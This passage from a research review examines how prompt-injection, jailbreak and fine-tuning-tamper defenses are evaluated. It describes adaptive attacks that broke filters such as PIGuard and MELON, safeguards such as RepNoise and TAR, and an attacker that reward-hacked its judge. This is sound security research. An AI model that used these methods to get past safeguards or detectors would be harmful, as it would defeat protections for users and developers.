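4. Update the search, for instance by changing the pool of candidates or retraining the model that writes them.

They built several attacks that follow this pattern. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model with no safety training writes a candidate, sees the defended system's reply and a score, and tries again. Each session lasts five rounds and is scored by its best attempt. The attack runs 32 sessions per sample, or 160 attempts, and then adjusts the attacking model's weights so that it repeats what worked better than average. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper that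 proposed the defense.

The search attack refines a pool of past attempts without changing any model weights. It sorts the pool by length and diversity so that no single style dominates. At each step, it gives Gemini-2.5 Pro a few of these attempts with the target's replies and prompts it for eight new candidates. A second language model scores each result from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would give the search nothing to improve on. The limit is 800 queries per scenario, but progress usually stops after 100 to 200.

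### Twelve defenses

The twelve defenses fall into four families:

- Prompting defenses change the text the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimized to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defenses change the model. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections.
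- Filters are separate detectors that look for attacks. The study covered Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming data, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If both runs make the same function call, it concludes that the data caused the call.

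The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of targets against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The attack's score against Data Sentinel stayed low for much of the training and then rose suddenly, so an evaluator who stopped early would have concluded that the defense was strong.

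The search attack reached a 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. The table shows its results against the other seven defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use email, calendars and similar tools. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini-2.5 Pro, and the static attack is AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static ASR | Search ASR | Search ASR on GPT-5 Mini |
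|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

### Comparing each defense with no defense

Spotlighting made almost no difference under either attack. The static attack succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 30% of the time against the undefended model, while the adaptive attack succeeded 99% and 100% of the time. The static test correctly showed that Spotlighting offered little protection, but it understated how often an attack could succeed. It was more misleading for MELON and PIGuard, which appeared to stop every attack in the static test but let most of the adaptive attacks through.

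PIGuard gave the most protection on Gemini-2.5 Pro, cutting attack success by 29 points, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI reduced task completion as much and stopped far fewer attacks, so blocking a lot of text doesn't fully explain PIGuard's protection. Still, few companies would deploy an agent that fails at almost half the tasks it could otherwise do.

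On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defense, so it couldn't show whether any defense helped. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting, which did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. This seems inconsistent with the study's conclusion that prompting defenses add no robustness. The 28-point gap is too large to attribute to the choice of 80 scenarios, but it could come from the search, because Nasr and colleagues ran it once per scenario and noted that results varied a lot between runs.

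They expect that several parallel runs would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this. If each run had an independent 47% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of three runs would succeed in about 85% of scenarios (1 − 0.53³). If the same scenarios resisted every time, the figure would stay at 47%. The early plateau suggests that fresh starts would help more than longer runs.

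Nasr and colleagues usually reported only one automated attack per defense, which affects what their figures mean. A second attack could add little to a 99% success rate, but a 71% rate might have been higher under reinforcement learning.

They also didn't tune the search attack's hyperparameters. They compared two search algorithms, found that one worked better in a few settings, and used it everywhere. This makes the high success rates more worrying, since an attacker wouldn't need expert tuning to match them. The lower rates, especially on GPT-5 Mini, are weak evidence of robustness.

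Lastly, Nasr and colleagues did not adjust the detectors' thresholds, so the results apply to the detectors as set up in the study, not to the best trade-off each could offer. Loosening PIGuard's threshold would let more ordinary tasks through, but probably more attacks as well. They doubt that the detectors' small gains would remain if false alarms were kept to an acceptable rate.

The search had access to the detectors' confidence scores as well as their decisions, whereas an outsider attacking a hosted service might get only the decisions. Against MELON on the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how the defense works and 95% of the time with them, so most of its success came from feedback and persistence. With the details, it produced injections that applied only when the agent was doing the user's real task, so MELON's second run looked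 clean.

The study left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its function calls before reading any untrusted data. The attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios because the data could not change the plan. Nasr and colleagues point out that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The result for twelve defenses is strong evidence against relying on prompts, training or detectors alone, and human contestants also broke every scenario they were given. But the result does not cover systems that restrict what an agent can do.

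### Earlier results on small agents and on Gemini

Seven months earlier, Zhan and colleagues had broken eight defenses against prompt injection by fitting the attack to each one. They used two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and 100 test cases, and gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defense. For a defense with a detector, they added a second goal to GCG's loss:

L = α · L(attack) + (1 − α) · L(detection)

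The first part falls as the agent becomes more likely to obey the injection, and the second falls as the detector becomes more likely to call the text harmless. When the agent and the detector divided text into tokens differently, the attack switched between the two goals at each step.

Another defense rejected text that looked like gibberish. GCG tends to produce such text, so Zhan and colleagues used an optimizer whose output is more natural. For a defense that paraphrased incoming data, they first found a string that successfully attacked the agent, then a second string that made the paraphraser output the first.

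Every attack succeeded more than half the time. The Protect AI detector, which Nasr and colleagues later broke with other methods, flagged 61% of the original injections. It flagged 1% of the optimized injections on one agent and 10% on the other.

The study reports both fixed and optimized attacks on the defended agents, but its main results for the undefended agents include only the fixed attack, which succeeded just 9% of the time on Llama3-8B. The adaptive results therefore show that an attacker can get around all eight defenses, but not how much protection each one adds against an optimized attack. GCG's success doesn't contradict the doubts about gradient attacks, because these models were small and the attacker could read their weights.

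Shi and colleagues gave the attacker a harder task, in which a single injected text had to steal private information across hundreds of conversations the attacker had never seen. They tested eight added defenses on Gemini 2.0 with three attacks, first with texts optimized against the undefended model, then with texts optimized against each defense. The adaptive texts did at least as well as the original ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defense. They did worse in the other eight, and the researchers suspect this is the text equivalent of obfuscated gradients.

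One of the eight defenses held up fairly well. It adds a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. The best black-box attack was TAP, a tree search in which a language model writes variations on promising attempts. Adapting TAP to this defense raised the attack's success rate from 1.2% to 10.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may suit their simple test too well, and that it could block sharing that the user intends.

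Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The success rate of 1,799 prompts optimized against the older model fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 itself gave less reassuring results. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
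| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-token search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The TAP results show that training made little difference in the calendar scenario, although the last row alone would suggest that it had almost solved the problem. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness. They also acknowledge that the training data and the test used the same kinds of attack, so a new kind might succeed more often. These figures are for the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

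### How researchers have tested defenses since

Some papers from 2026 use adaptive search. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker by reinforcement learning against each version of a model, including the undefended one, so the attack has the same chance to adapt to each version. Many earlier papers lack this comparison. Each prompt to the attacker includes four examples from a pool of 16 handwritten injections, which may keep the search close to known attacks.

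*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports the success rate of the best attack on each defense, averaged across defenses. On Qwen3-4B, this average rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Static tests therefore underestimated attack success on both models, but by much less than the largest gaps in the study by Nasr and colleagues.

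Other papers use the word "adaptive" for something weaker. *MINE* (November 2026) tests a filter that removes suspicious passages from documents against an attacker who knows the full algorithm. The attacker uses that knowledge to place two relevant-looking passages at opposite ends of a document, and succeeds 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on a longer version. This is a sensible first attack, but it is a single design by the people who built the filter. It also doesn't revise the text after a failure, the step that made the difference in the other studies.

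In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine configurations. It eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself, but in 15,000 attempts it got no secrets past ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. Such a check can only stop text on its way to the user, so the result is weak evidence about injections that make an agent take an action.

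The defenses that Nasr and colleagues left out need different attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing systems such as CaMeL, which control an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the defense's rules and tries to forge the labels that mark where data came from, persuade a person to approve a harmful action, or find leaks that the rules allow. An attack that only rewrites the injected text would miss these routes.

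*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static injections had largely stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, the paper says, recent Gemini models and some Claude models also resisted more than 99% of the attacks that people had written for a large public contest. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker in which teams of agents work on the same injection, share notes and see each other's best attempts. This attacker still broke into the most robust models they tested, including versions of Gemini without its external safeguards.

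All the models became less robust when a more capable language model ran the attack. The choice of attacking model is therefore one of the attack's most important settings, and a robustness figure can become outdated even if the defense doesn't change. Old evaluations are hard to repeat because, according to Kurakin and colleagues, most developers of adaptive attacks keep their code or attacking models private for fear of misuse. The one attacker they could reproduce had a very low success rate, even on older models.

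### Indirect Harm Optimization

*Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) introduces Indirect Harm Optimization (IHO), a method intended to give jailbreak research something like AutoAttack. IHO trains an attacking model that anyone can run without adjusting it by hand for each defense. It needs only the target's replies, so it also works on a system with filters around the model.

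The attacking model starts with 32 blank tokens and fills them in to suit a given harmful request. The target answers, and a judge scores the answer for harm from 0 to 1. IHO pairs the highest-scoring prompts with the lowest-scoring ones and trains the attacking model to prefer the higher-scoring prompt in each pair. It then repeats the process with new attempts from the improved model, for up to six cycles.

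A revised version of *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) trained its attacker, IHO, on 60 harmful requests and kept 40 others for testing. On the test requests, IHO succeeded 72% of the time against Circuit Breakers, compared with 25% for the best older attack. With a detector added, the figures were 57% and 20%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model with an undisclosed filter, IHO reached 85% and the older attacks at most 27.5%. The researchers originally planned to attack OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account despite a research access grant.

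The comparison favours IHO in two ways. First, Limbach and colleagues tried many combinations of learning rate, score threshold and other settings for IHO, but ran most of the older attacks at their defaults. They did keep the 40 test requests out of this tuning, though. Second, they allowed every attack 512 attempts per request, but this limit appears to exclude IHO's training, which by the published settings used about 1,500 additional attempts for each of the 60 training requests. IHO's lead over the older attacks on defended models is large enough that equal tuning might not remove it, but these results don't show how much it would shrink.

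IHO also can't yet serve as a single fixed test. An attacker trained on a weakly protected model did badly against strongly protected ones, so an evaluator has to retrain it for some defenses. If IHO becomes the standard, developers could overfit to it, as they can to AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target for defenses.

### When the attack fools the judge

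The first section showed that a measured attack success rate can't exceed the rate the strongest attacker would reach, provided the scoring is correct. With an unreliable judge this no longer holds, and more effort by the attacker can make the error worse. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful with probability q. If the errors are independent, then after n harmless answers the chance of at least one false success is

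1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of failed attempts as successes, ten failed attempts produce at least one false success about 1% of the time, 512 do so 40% of the time, and 10,000 almost always do. Extra attempts can therefore raise the measured success rate by exposing either real weaknesses or judging errors.

An attack's measured success also depends on the score at which an answer counts as harmful. The table shows results from the revised IHO paper for attacks on Circuit Breakers, using the 60 training requests and two cut-offs on the same judge's scale.

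| Attack | Success at 0.5 | Success at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7% | 0% |
| Best-of-N (random changes to the request) | 55% | 5% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a trained attacker) | 50% | 13% |
| Untrained version of IHO's attacker | 83% | 32% |
| IHO | 100% | 62% |

Best-of-N beats Jailbreak-R1 at the lower cut-off and loses to it at the higher one. Limbach and colleagues chose 0.8 because earlier work had found fewer false successes at that cut-off, but some remained. When one of the researchers read every answer that the judge had marked as harmful for the untrained attacker on Circuit Breakers, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 11.7%.

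An earlier audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), compared four judges with more than 6,000 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after it. Asking several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

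The coin-flip result applies only to difficult cases, because a first automatic judge had already labelled every answer in the audit as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. These difficult cases still decide an attack success rate, since a single misjudged answer can turn a failed attack into a reported success.

Training an attacker on a judge's scores also risks reward hacking, in which the attacker learns to raise its score without doing what the judge is supposed to measure. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ. Their attacker found that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score without testing the defense. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

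Limbach and colleagues tested for reward hacking by scoring IHO with a second judge not used in training. On the new requests, IHO beat its untrained version against Circuit Breakers by 47 points with the training judge but by only 10 with the second. For two other training defenses, the gains were 22 and 30 points with the first judge and 20 and 25 with the second, so those results look sound. The gap for Circuit Breakers is harder to interpret, because IHO may have learned to exploit the first judge, or the second may have scored the untrained attacker too highly, since Circuit Breakers often produces gibberish that is hard to score.

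Human labels can correct part of the error. If people find that a fraction p of the answers the judge marked as harmful really are harmful, and the judge marked K answers to one request, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.2, one marked answer gives a 20% chance and ten give 89%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to collect several marked answers per request instead of stopping at the first. The formula assumes independent errors, so it will overestimate the attack's success if the judge keeps making the same mistake on the same request.

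For prompt injection, an evaluator can often avoid using a judge. Kurakin and colleagues give the attacker a goal, such as getting the model to make a particular function call, and a program compares the resulting call with the intended one. Partial credit for the right function or some of the right details guides the search, but only a near-exact match counts as a success. The goals are mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the test measures a model's ability to ignore injected instructions separately from its ability to recognise a dangerous request. A model that fails the test might therefore still refuse to do something harmful.

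## Tuning both sides by the same search procedure

Searching for jailbreaks and training a model to resist them are different kinds of work, so it is hard to say when both sides have had an equal chance to tune. The comparison is easier for defenses of open-weight models against harmful fine-tuning, because both the defense and the attack are training runs. The developer finishes the defense before releasing the weights, and the attack starts from those weights. Both have a learning rate, a number of steps and a set of training examples, so the same software can search over the settings of either. The first papers on these defenses did not take advantage of this, and other researchers later overturned some of their conclusions by changing small details of the attack.

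### RepNoise and TAR

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, proposed RepNoise, which tries to erase the information a model would need to relearn harmful answers. It trains the model so that its internal activations on harmful text look like random noise. The training loss has three parts:

L = L(harmless) + w₁ · L(noise) − w₂ · L(harmful)

The first part preserves ordinary ability. The second measures how far the activations on harmful text are from noise. The third is the model's error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training increases this error.

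Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR, which rehearses the attack. It starts from a model already trained to scramble its activations on hazardous text. In each of 750 rounds, it simulates a 64-step fine-tuning attack, measures how well the safeguard survived at several points along the way, and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

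λ · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + L_retain(θ)

L_retain preserves general ability. For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is low when the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried raising the attacker's loss, but the model learned to raise it only for the first few steps, and the attack soon recovered.

Both defenses looked strong in their original evaluations. Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise by attacking Llama-2-7B-Chat with up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, then using a classifier to score the model's replies from 0 (harmless) to 1. After six attacks, the undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model between 0.08 and 0.13. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. In the revised version of their paper, the undefended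 Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%, and the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 attacks. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 67.3% to 54.7%.

### What the original papers disclosed

RepNoise was tuned over far more settings than the attack. Rosati and colleagues searched over five values of one loss weight, six of the other, seven learning rates and three training lengths. The full grid has 630 combinations. For the attack, they picked three learning rates "arbitrarily" from a range that made the model harmful without garbling its text, and combined them with two dataset sizes.

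The score depended heavily on which of those combinations was chosen. Against one of the six attacks, the published version of RepNoise scored 0.12. It scored 0.74 with twice the learning rate, 0.78 with two passes through the training data instead of one, 0.38 with a weight on the noise term ten times larger, and 0.75 with a weight ten times smaller. The search found a narrow set of settings that worked against an attack the paper also reported. The first section showed that this kind of selection can inflate a score.

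In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues describe a stronger attack that used 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about four times the highest rate in the main comparison. It raised harmfulness to 0.74. They left it out of the main results because they wanted to show settings at which the other methods had some success. That is reasonable for ranking defenses, since an attack that breaks all of them can't separate them, but it is a poor way to measure how much protection RepNoise gives. They do warn in a footnote to the main text that a thorough search over attack settings can defeat the method. Another table in the appendix covers eight more learning rates, but none between 10⁻⁴, where RepNoise still worked, and 5 × 10⁻⁴, where the model's text became incoherent, so it skips the range that contains the successful attack.

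The appendix also reports what happened with other random seeds.

| Attack | Seed 42 (used in the main results) | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Rosati and colleagues say they chose seed 42 at random and did not optimize it. They also say they did not average over seeds in the main paper because of the method's sensitivity, but that sensitivity makes a single seed uninformative. The appendix text also contradicts its table by describing seed 17 as resisting longer and stronger attacks than the table shows.

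The attacker's data was another important setting. In the main results, RepNoise trained on the same examples that the attacker used. It held up almost as well against unseen examples from the same collection, but not against examples from a different collection. An attack with 100 questions from a second collection raised harmfulness to 0.74, while the same attack with 100 examples from the original collection reached 0.06. Training RepNoise on other questions from the second collection fixed this, but a developer can't know what data every future attacker will gather.

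Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against many more attacks, varying the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, data and type of fine-tuning. They disclose adding some of these after finding attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR. One such attack fine-tunes the model first on harmless material, then on hazardous biology. When they included a 64-step version of it in TAR's training, accuracy after the full 500-step attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Average accuracy across all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

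This was a sensible way to improve the defense, but the 35.2% partly reflects attacks that TAR was trained against. The figure is also an average across attacks, while a real attacker would use whichever one works best. TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained only a small number of added parameters or used learning rates unlike those in TAR's training.

### The same attacks with the data shuffled

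Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran both evaluations on the developers' released models. For RepNoise, they kept the original code, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them instead of presenting them in a fixed order.

Qi and colleagues ran the attack five times at each learning rate, with the data shuffled. At 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defense. At these rates, Rosati and colleagues had measured harmfulness scores of about 0.72 for the undefended model and about 0.12 for the model defended with RepNoise. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published figures when they turned shuffling off, so the figures were accurate for the data order in the original code. But an attack with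 10,000 examples took Rosati and colleagues 26 minutes on four GPUs, so an attacker could try five orders in a little over two hours.

TAR failed in the same way. In the conference version of the study, Qi and colleagues report that they ran three of the original 1,000-step attacks with five seeds each, and that changing the seed alone could defeat the defense. They also designed two new attacks with the same learning rate and number of steps as the originals. Both raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it. One used only biology text that TAR's training was supposed to leave the model able to learn. Across the two defenses, they found that using another implementation of the same training procedure, slightly changing the attack's settings, or reformatting the test prompts could also change the results drastically.

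These tests gave the attacker very little extra tuning. An evaluator who reruns an attack five times and keeps the worst result has used a tuning budget of five runs. This was enough to reverse the conclusion, which suggests that the original evaluations had measured the defenses' resistance to particular runs.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and corrected their paper. They traced part of the problem to a software library that used its default seed instead of the seeds they had set, so the test attacks presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. They also found that the data meant to preserve general ability contained a lot of the hazardous material that the model was supposed to forget. This left a weakness that could be exploited through prompts alone. Cleaning the data and retraining the model removed it.

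After these corrections, TAR resisted 500 steps of fine-tuning consistently across data orders, but its resistance between 500 and 1,000 steps depended on the order. The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps, uses 500 steps in its standard attacks, and averages each result over three seeds.

The narrower claim is much better supported. Attacks of 500 steps are almost eight times as long as the ones used in TAR's training, so the defense generalizes to longer attacks. But the standard attack now stops at about the point where TAR becomes unreliable, and an attacker who has the weights can train for longer. Qi and colleagues point out that a limited claim can still be useful if the limit is explicit. For example, the TL-15 rating for safes means a safe withstands an expert with common burglary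 tools for 15 minutes.

### TamperBench's search over attacks

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues replaced hand-picked attack settings with an automatic search. For most combinations of attack and model, it works like this:

1. A program called Optuna proposes settings for the attack. It chooses a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, a length of 16 to 1,024 steps, a constant or falling learning rate, and one of three prompt formats. For LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, it also chooses their size.
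2. The attack trains a fresh copy of the model with these settings, usually on 1,350 examples.
3. An automatic judge scores the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. The model also answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.
4. Optuna uses the harmfulness scores so far to propose the next settings, until it has run 40 trials.
5. The evaluator discards every trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, and reports the most harmful of the rest.

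The limit on lost ability keeps the search from reporting attacks that severely damage the model's abilities. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack got only 18% of MMLU-Pro questions right, down from 59%. A model in that state may comply with any request but be of little use to a criminal. Optuna optimizes only for harmfulness, though, so it can use many of its 40 trials on settings that the evaluator later discards.

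Hossain and colleagues used this procedure on 21 models, including five released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different defenses. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and one of the defended versions, CRL, reached 0.87.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The 10% limit doesn't penalize a defense for this damage, because it compares the attacked model with the defended model rather than the original. The damage probably doesn't explain all of TAR's advantage, since its model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

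The search left out one of the nine attacks, the embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt. Hossain and colleagues ran it at published settings because it takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. It did comparatively little harm to the larger models in the main test. Those models may resist this kind of attack better, or the attack may have been weaker because it was not tuned.

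A search also can't improve a setting that it holds fixed. In a separate test with 70 trials per search, Hossain and colleagues let Optuna choose from more optimizers and found no stronger attack. When they instead increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, the best harmfulness score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

### Tuning the defense as well

Hossain and colleagues next trained seven defenses themselves, on three models each, using the default settings from the original papers. Four of the seven left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. But the attacks had 40 tuning trials and the defenses had none, so the comparison had the opposite flaw from the early papers.

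Some default settings seemed not to suit the new models. CTRL, a defense that rewrites training data to make it safer, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of the two Llama models from about 0.4 to about 0.08, even though Hossain and colleagues had already reduced its training from 50 passes through the data to five. Ordinary training on the same data, without CTRL's rewriting, did just as much damage. The training settings or the choice of data therefore seem to be at fault, and the result is weak evidence about whether the idea behind CTRL works. Hossain and colleagues also found no benefit from another defense, RSN-Tune, even when they ran its developers' code.

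To deal with this problem, they tuned two of the defenses. Booster trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning would teach it as little as possible, and TAR-V is another research group's implementation of TAR. Because researchers had designed several of these defenses for less powerful attackers, Hossain and colleagues also created a weak attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. For each model, they then did the following:

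1. Run 40 trials of the weak attack on the undefended model and keep the most harmful settings.
2. Run 30 trials of the defense, attack each resulting model with those settings, and keep the defense that ends up least harmful.
3. Search again for the best settings of both the weak attack and a full-strength LoRA attack, this time against the chosen defense.

The last step gives the attacker a chance to respond to the tuned defense.

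Tuning the defenses helped considerably against the weak attack. Untuned Booster left harmfulness at 0.56 on both Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama-3-8B, while tuned Booster cut it to 0.07 on the first and 0.41 on the second. With TAR-V, it fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defenses, whether tuned or not.

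These results help show whether Booster failed because of its settings or because of the method itself. Its poor result against the weak attack on Qwen3-8B came largely from its default settings, so an evaluator who tested only those would have underestimated the method. Its failure against the strong attack is harder to blame on settings, because the ones that worked well against the weak attack did not help. The tuned Booster might be useful to a company that limits how long customers can fine-tune its model and screens out most harmful data, but it would not protect weights that anyone can download.

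The 30 trials tuned Booster to resist only the weak attack, 64 steps of mostly harmless data, so the experiment doesn't show that Booster must fail against the strong attack. Different settings might resist a longer attack better. Testing this would mean repeating the second step with the strong attack in place of the weak one.

To save computing, the protocol tests all 30 versions of the defense against one set of attack settings instead of tuning the attack separately against each version. If each search in the last step uses 40 trials, the whole procedure needs 40 + 30 + 80 = 150 attack runs for each defense on each model. Separate tuning would take 30 × 40 = 1,200 runs. The shortcut may select a version that resists those settings but is weak against others. The final search would reveal the weakness, but it wouldn't find the version that should have been selected.

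The two sides also face different rules. An attack doesn't count if it reduces the model's general ability by more than 10%, but defenses are chosen only by harmfulness, so the search could in principle choose one that leaves the model useless. In practice, the tuned defenses did less damage to general ability than the default ones in five of six cases.

Equal tuning also matters when comparing defenses with each other. Rosati and colleagues searched a large grid for RepNoise but reported only two settings of a competing defense, Vaccine. Brugere and colleagues avoid this imbalance in *INSEP* by giving every defense the same number of trials. Readers can easily check this rule, and it prevents researchers from giving their own method more attempts.

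Giving attacks and defenses the same number of trials can still favour the method with fewer settings to tune. The TamperBench search covers twelve settings for Booster, nine for TAR-V, and at most five for an attack. With only two values per setting, there would be 4,096 versions of Booster, 512 of TAR-V, and at most 32 of an attack. Thirty or forty trials would cover nearly all versions of the attack but under 1% of Booster's. An evaluator can check for this problem by plotting each method's best result so far against the number of trials. If a defense is still improving when its trials run out but the attack stopped improving much earlier, the defense probably needs more trials.

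### One attack, trained for longer

Zloczower and colleagues used a simpler test, keeping the attack's data and objective fixed and tracking the results as training continued. They applied six defenses to each of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Vaccine, VAA, Booster and SAM-unlearning are designed to stop harmful training from working, while CTRAP and SDD are designed to make it destroy the model's general ability. Each attack made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, for 3,375 steps. The researchers ran it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and tested each model at 21 points during training.

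All 72 runs increased harmfulness, by between 0.022 and 0.520 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean increase of 0.372. The defenses failed most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. At the same rate, the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with Vaccine raised harmfulness from 0.013 to 0.393 without reducing general ability, which rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

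VAA on Zephyr-7B-β was the main exception. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. However, the defense made the model much less useful. Its general ability score was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, and fell to 0.378 by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate.

In other runs, the attack succeeded only by damaging the model. At the highest learning rate, VAA on Qwen3-8B reached a harmfulness of 0.363 and then fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped 44%, from 0.455 to 0.255. CTRAP on Zephyr ended at a harmfulness of 0.521, with general ability down 13%, from 0.574 to 0.501. Under a limit on ability loss like TamperBench's, neither final model would count as a successful attack, although an earlier point in the same run might.

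The study is strong evidence that resistance to a short attack doesn't imply resistance to a longer one. But in most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model. Many of the defenses therefore failed well before the extra training began, and the long attack mainly showed the extent of the failure.

Because the attack was the same everywhere, the results also provide little evidence of what a tuned attacker could achieve. Apart from length, only the learning rate varied, across three values. The learning rate was still rising over the first 337 steps of each long run, so a search for the best short attack might have done better at the early checkpoints. VAA's good result on Zephyr should be tested with a proper search over attacks before anyone relies on it. Each run also used a single seed.

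### When the seed decides the ranking

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models several times with the same data and settings but different random seeds. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the exact scores varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on a harmless dataset scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Part of the variation came from randomness in how the model generated its answers. This difference of 0.09 between two runs of one method is more than twice the 0.04 that separated four of TamperBench's defenses from no defense.

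Some defenses vary far more than this. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, using a single seed for its main results on open-weight models. RepNoise did better under two attack settings, 20 passes through the data and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The paper then repeated both comparisons with three seeds. Lower scores mean less harmful answers.

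| Attack setting | Defense | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
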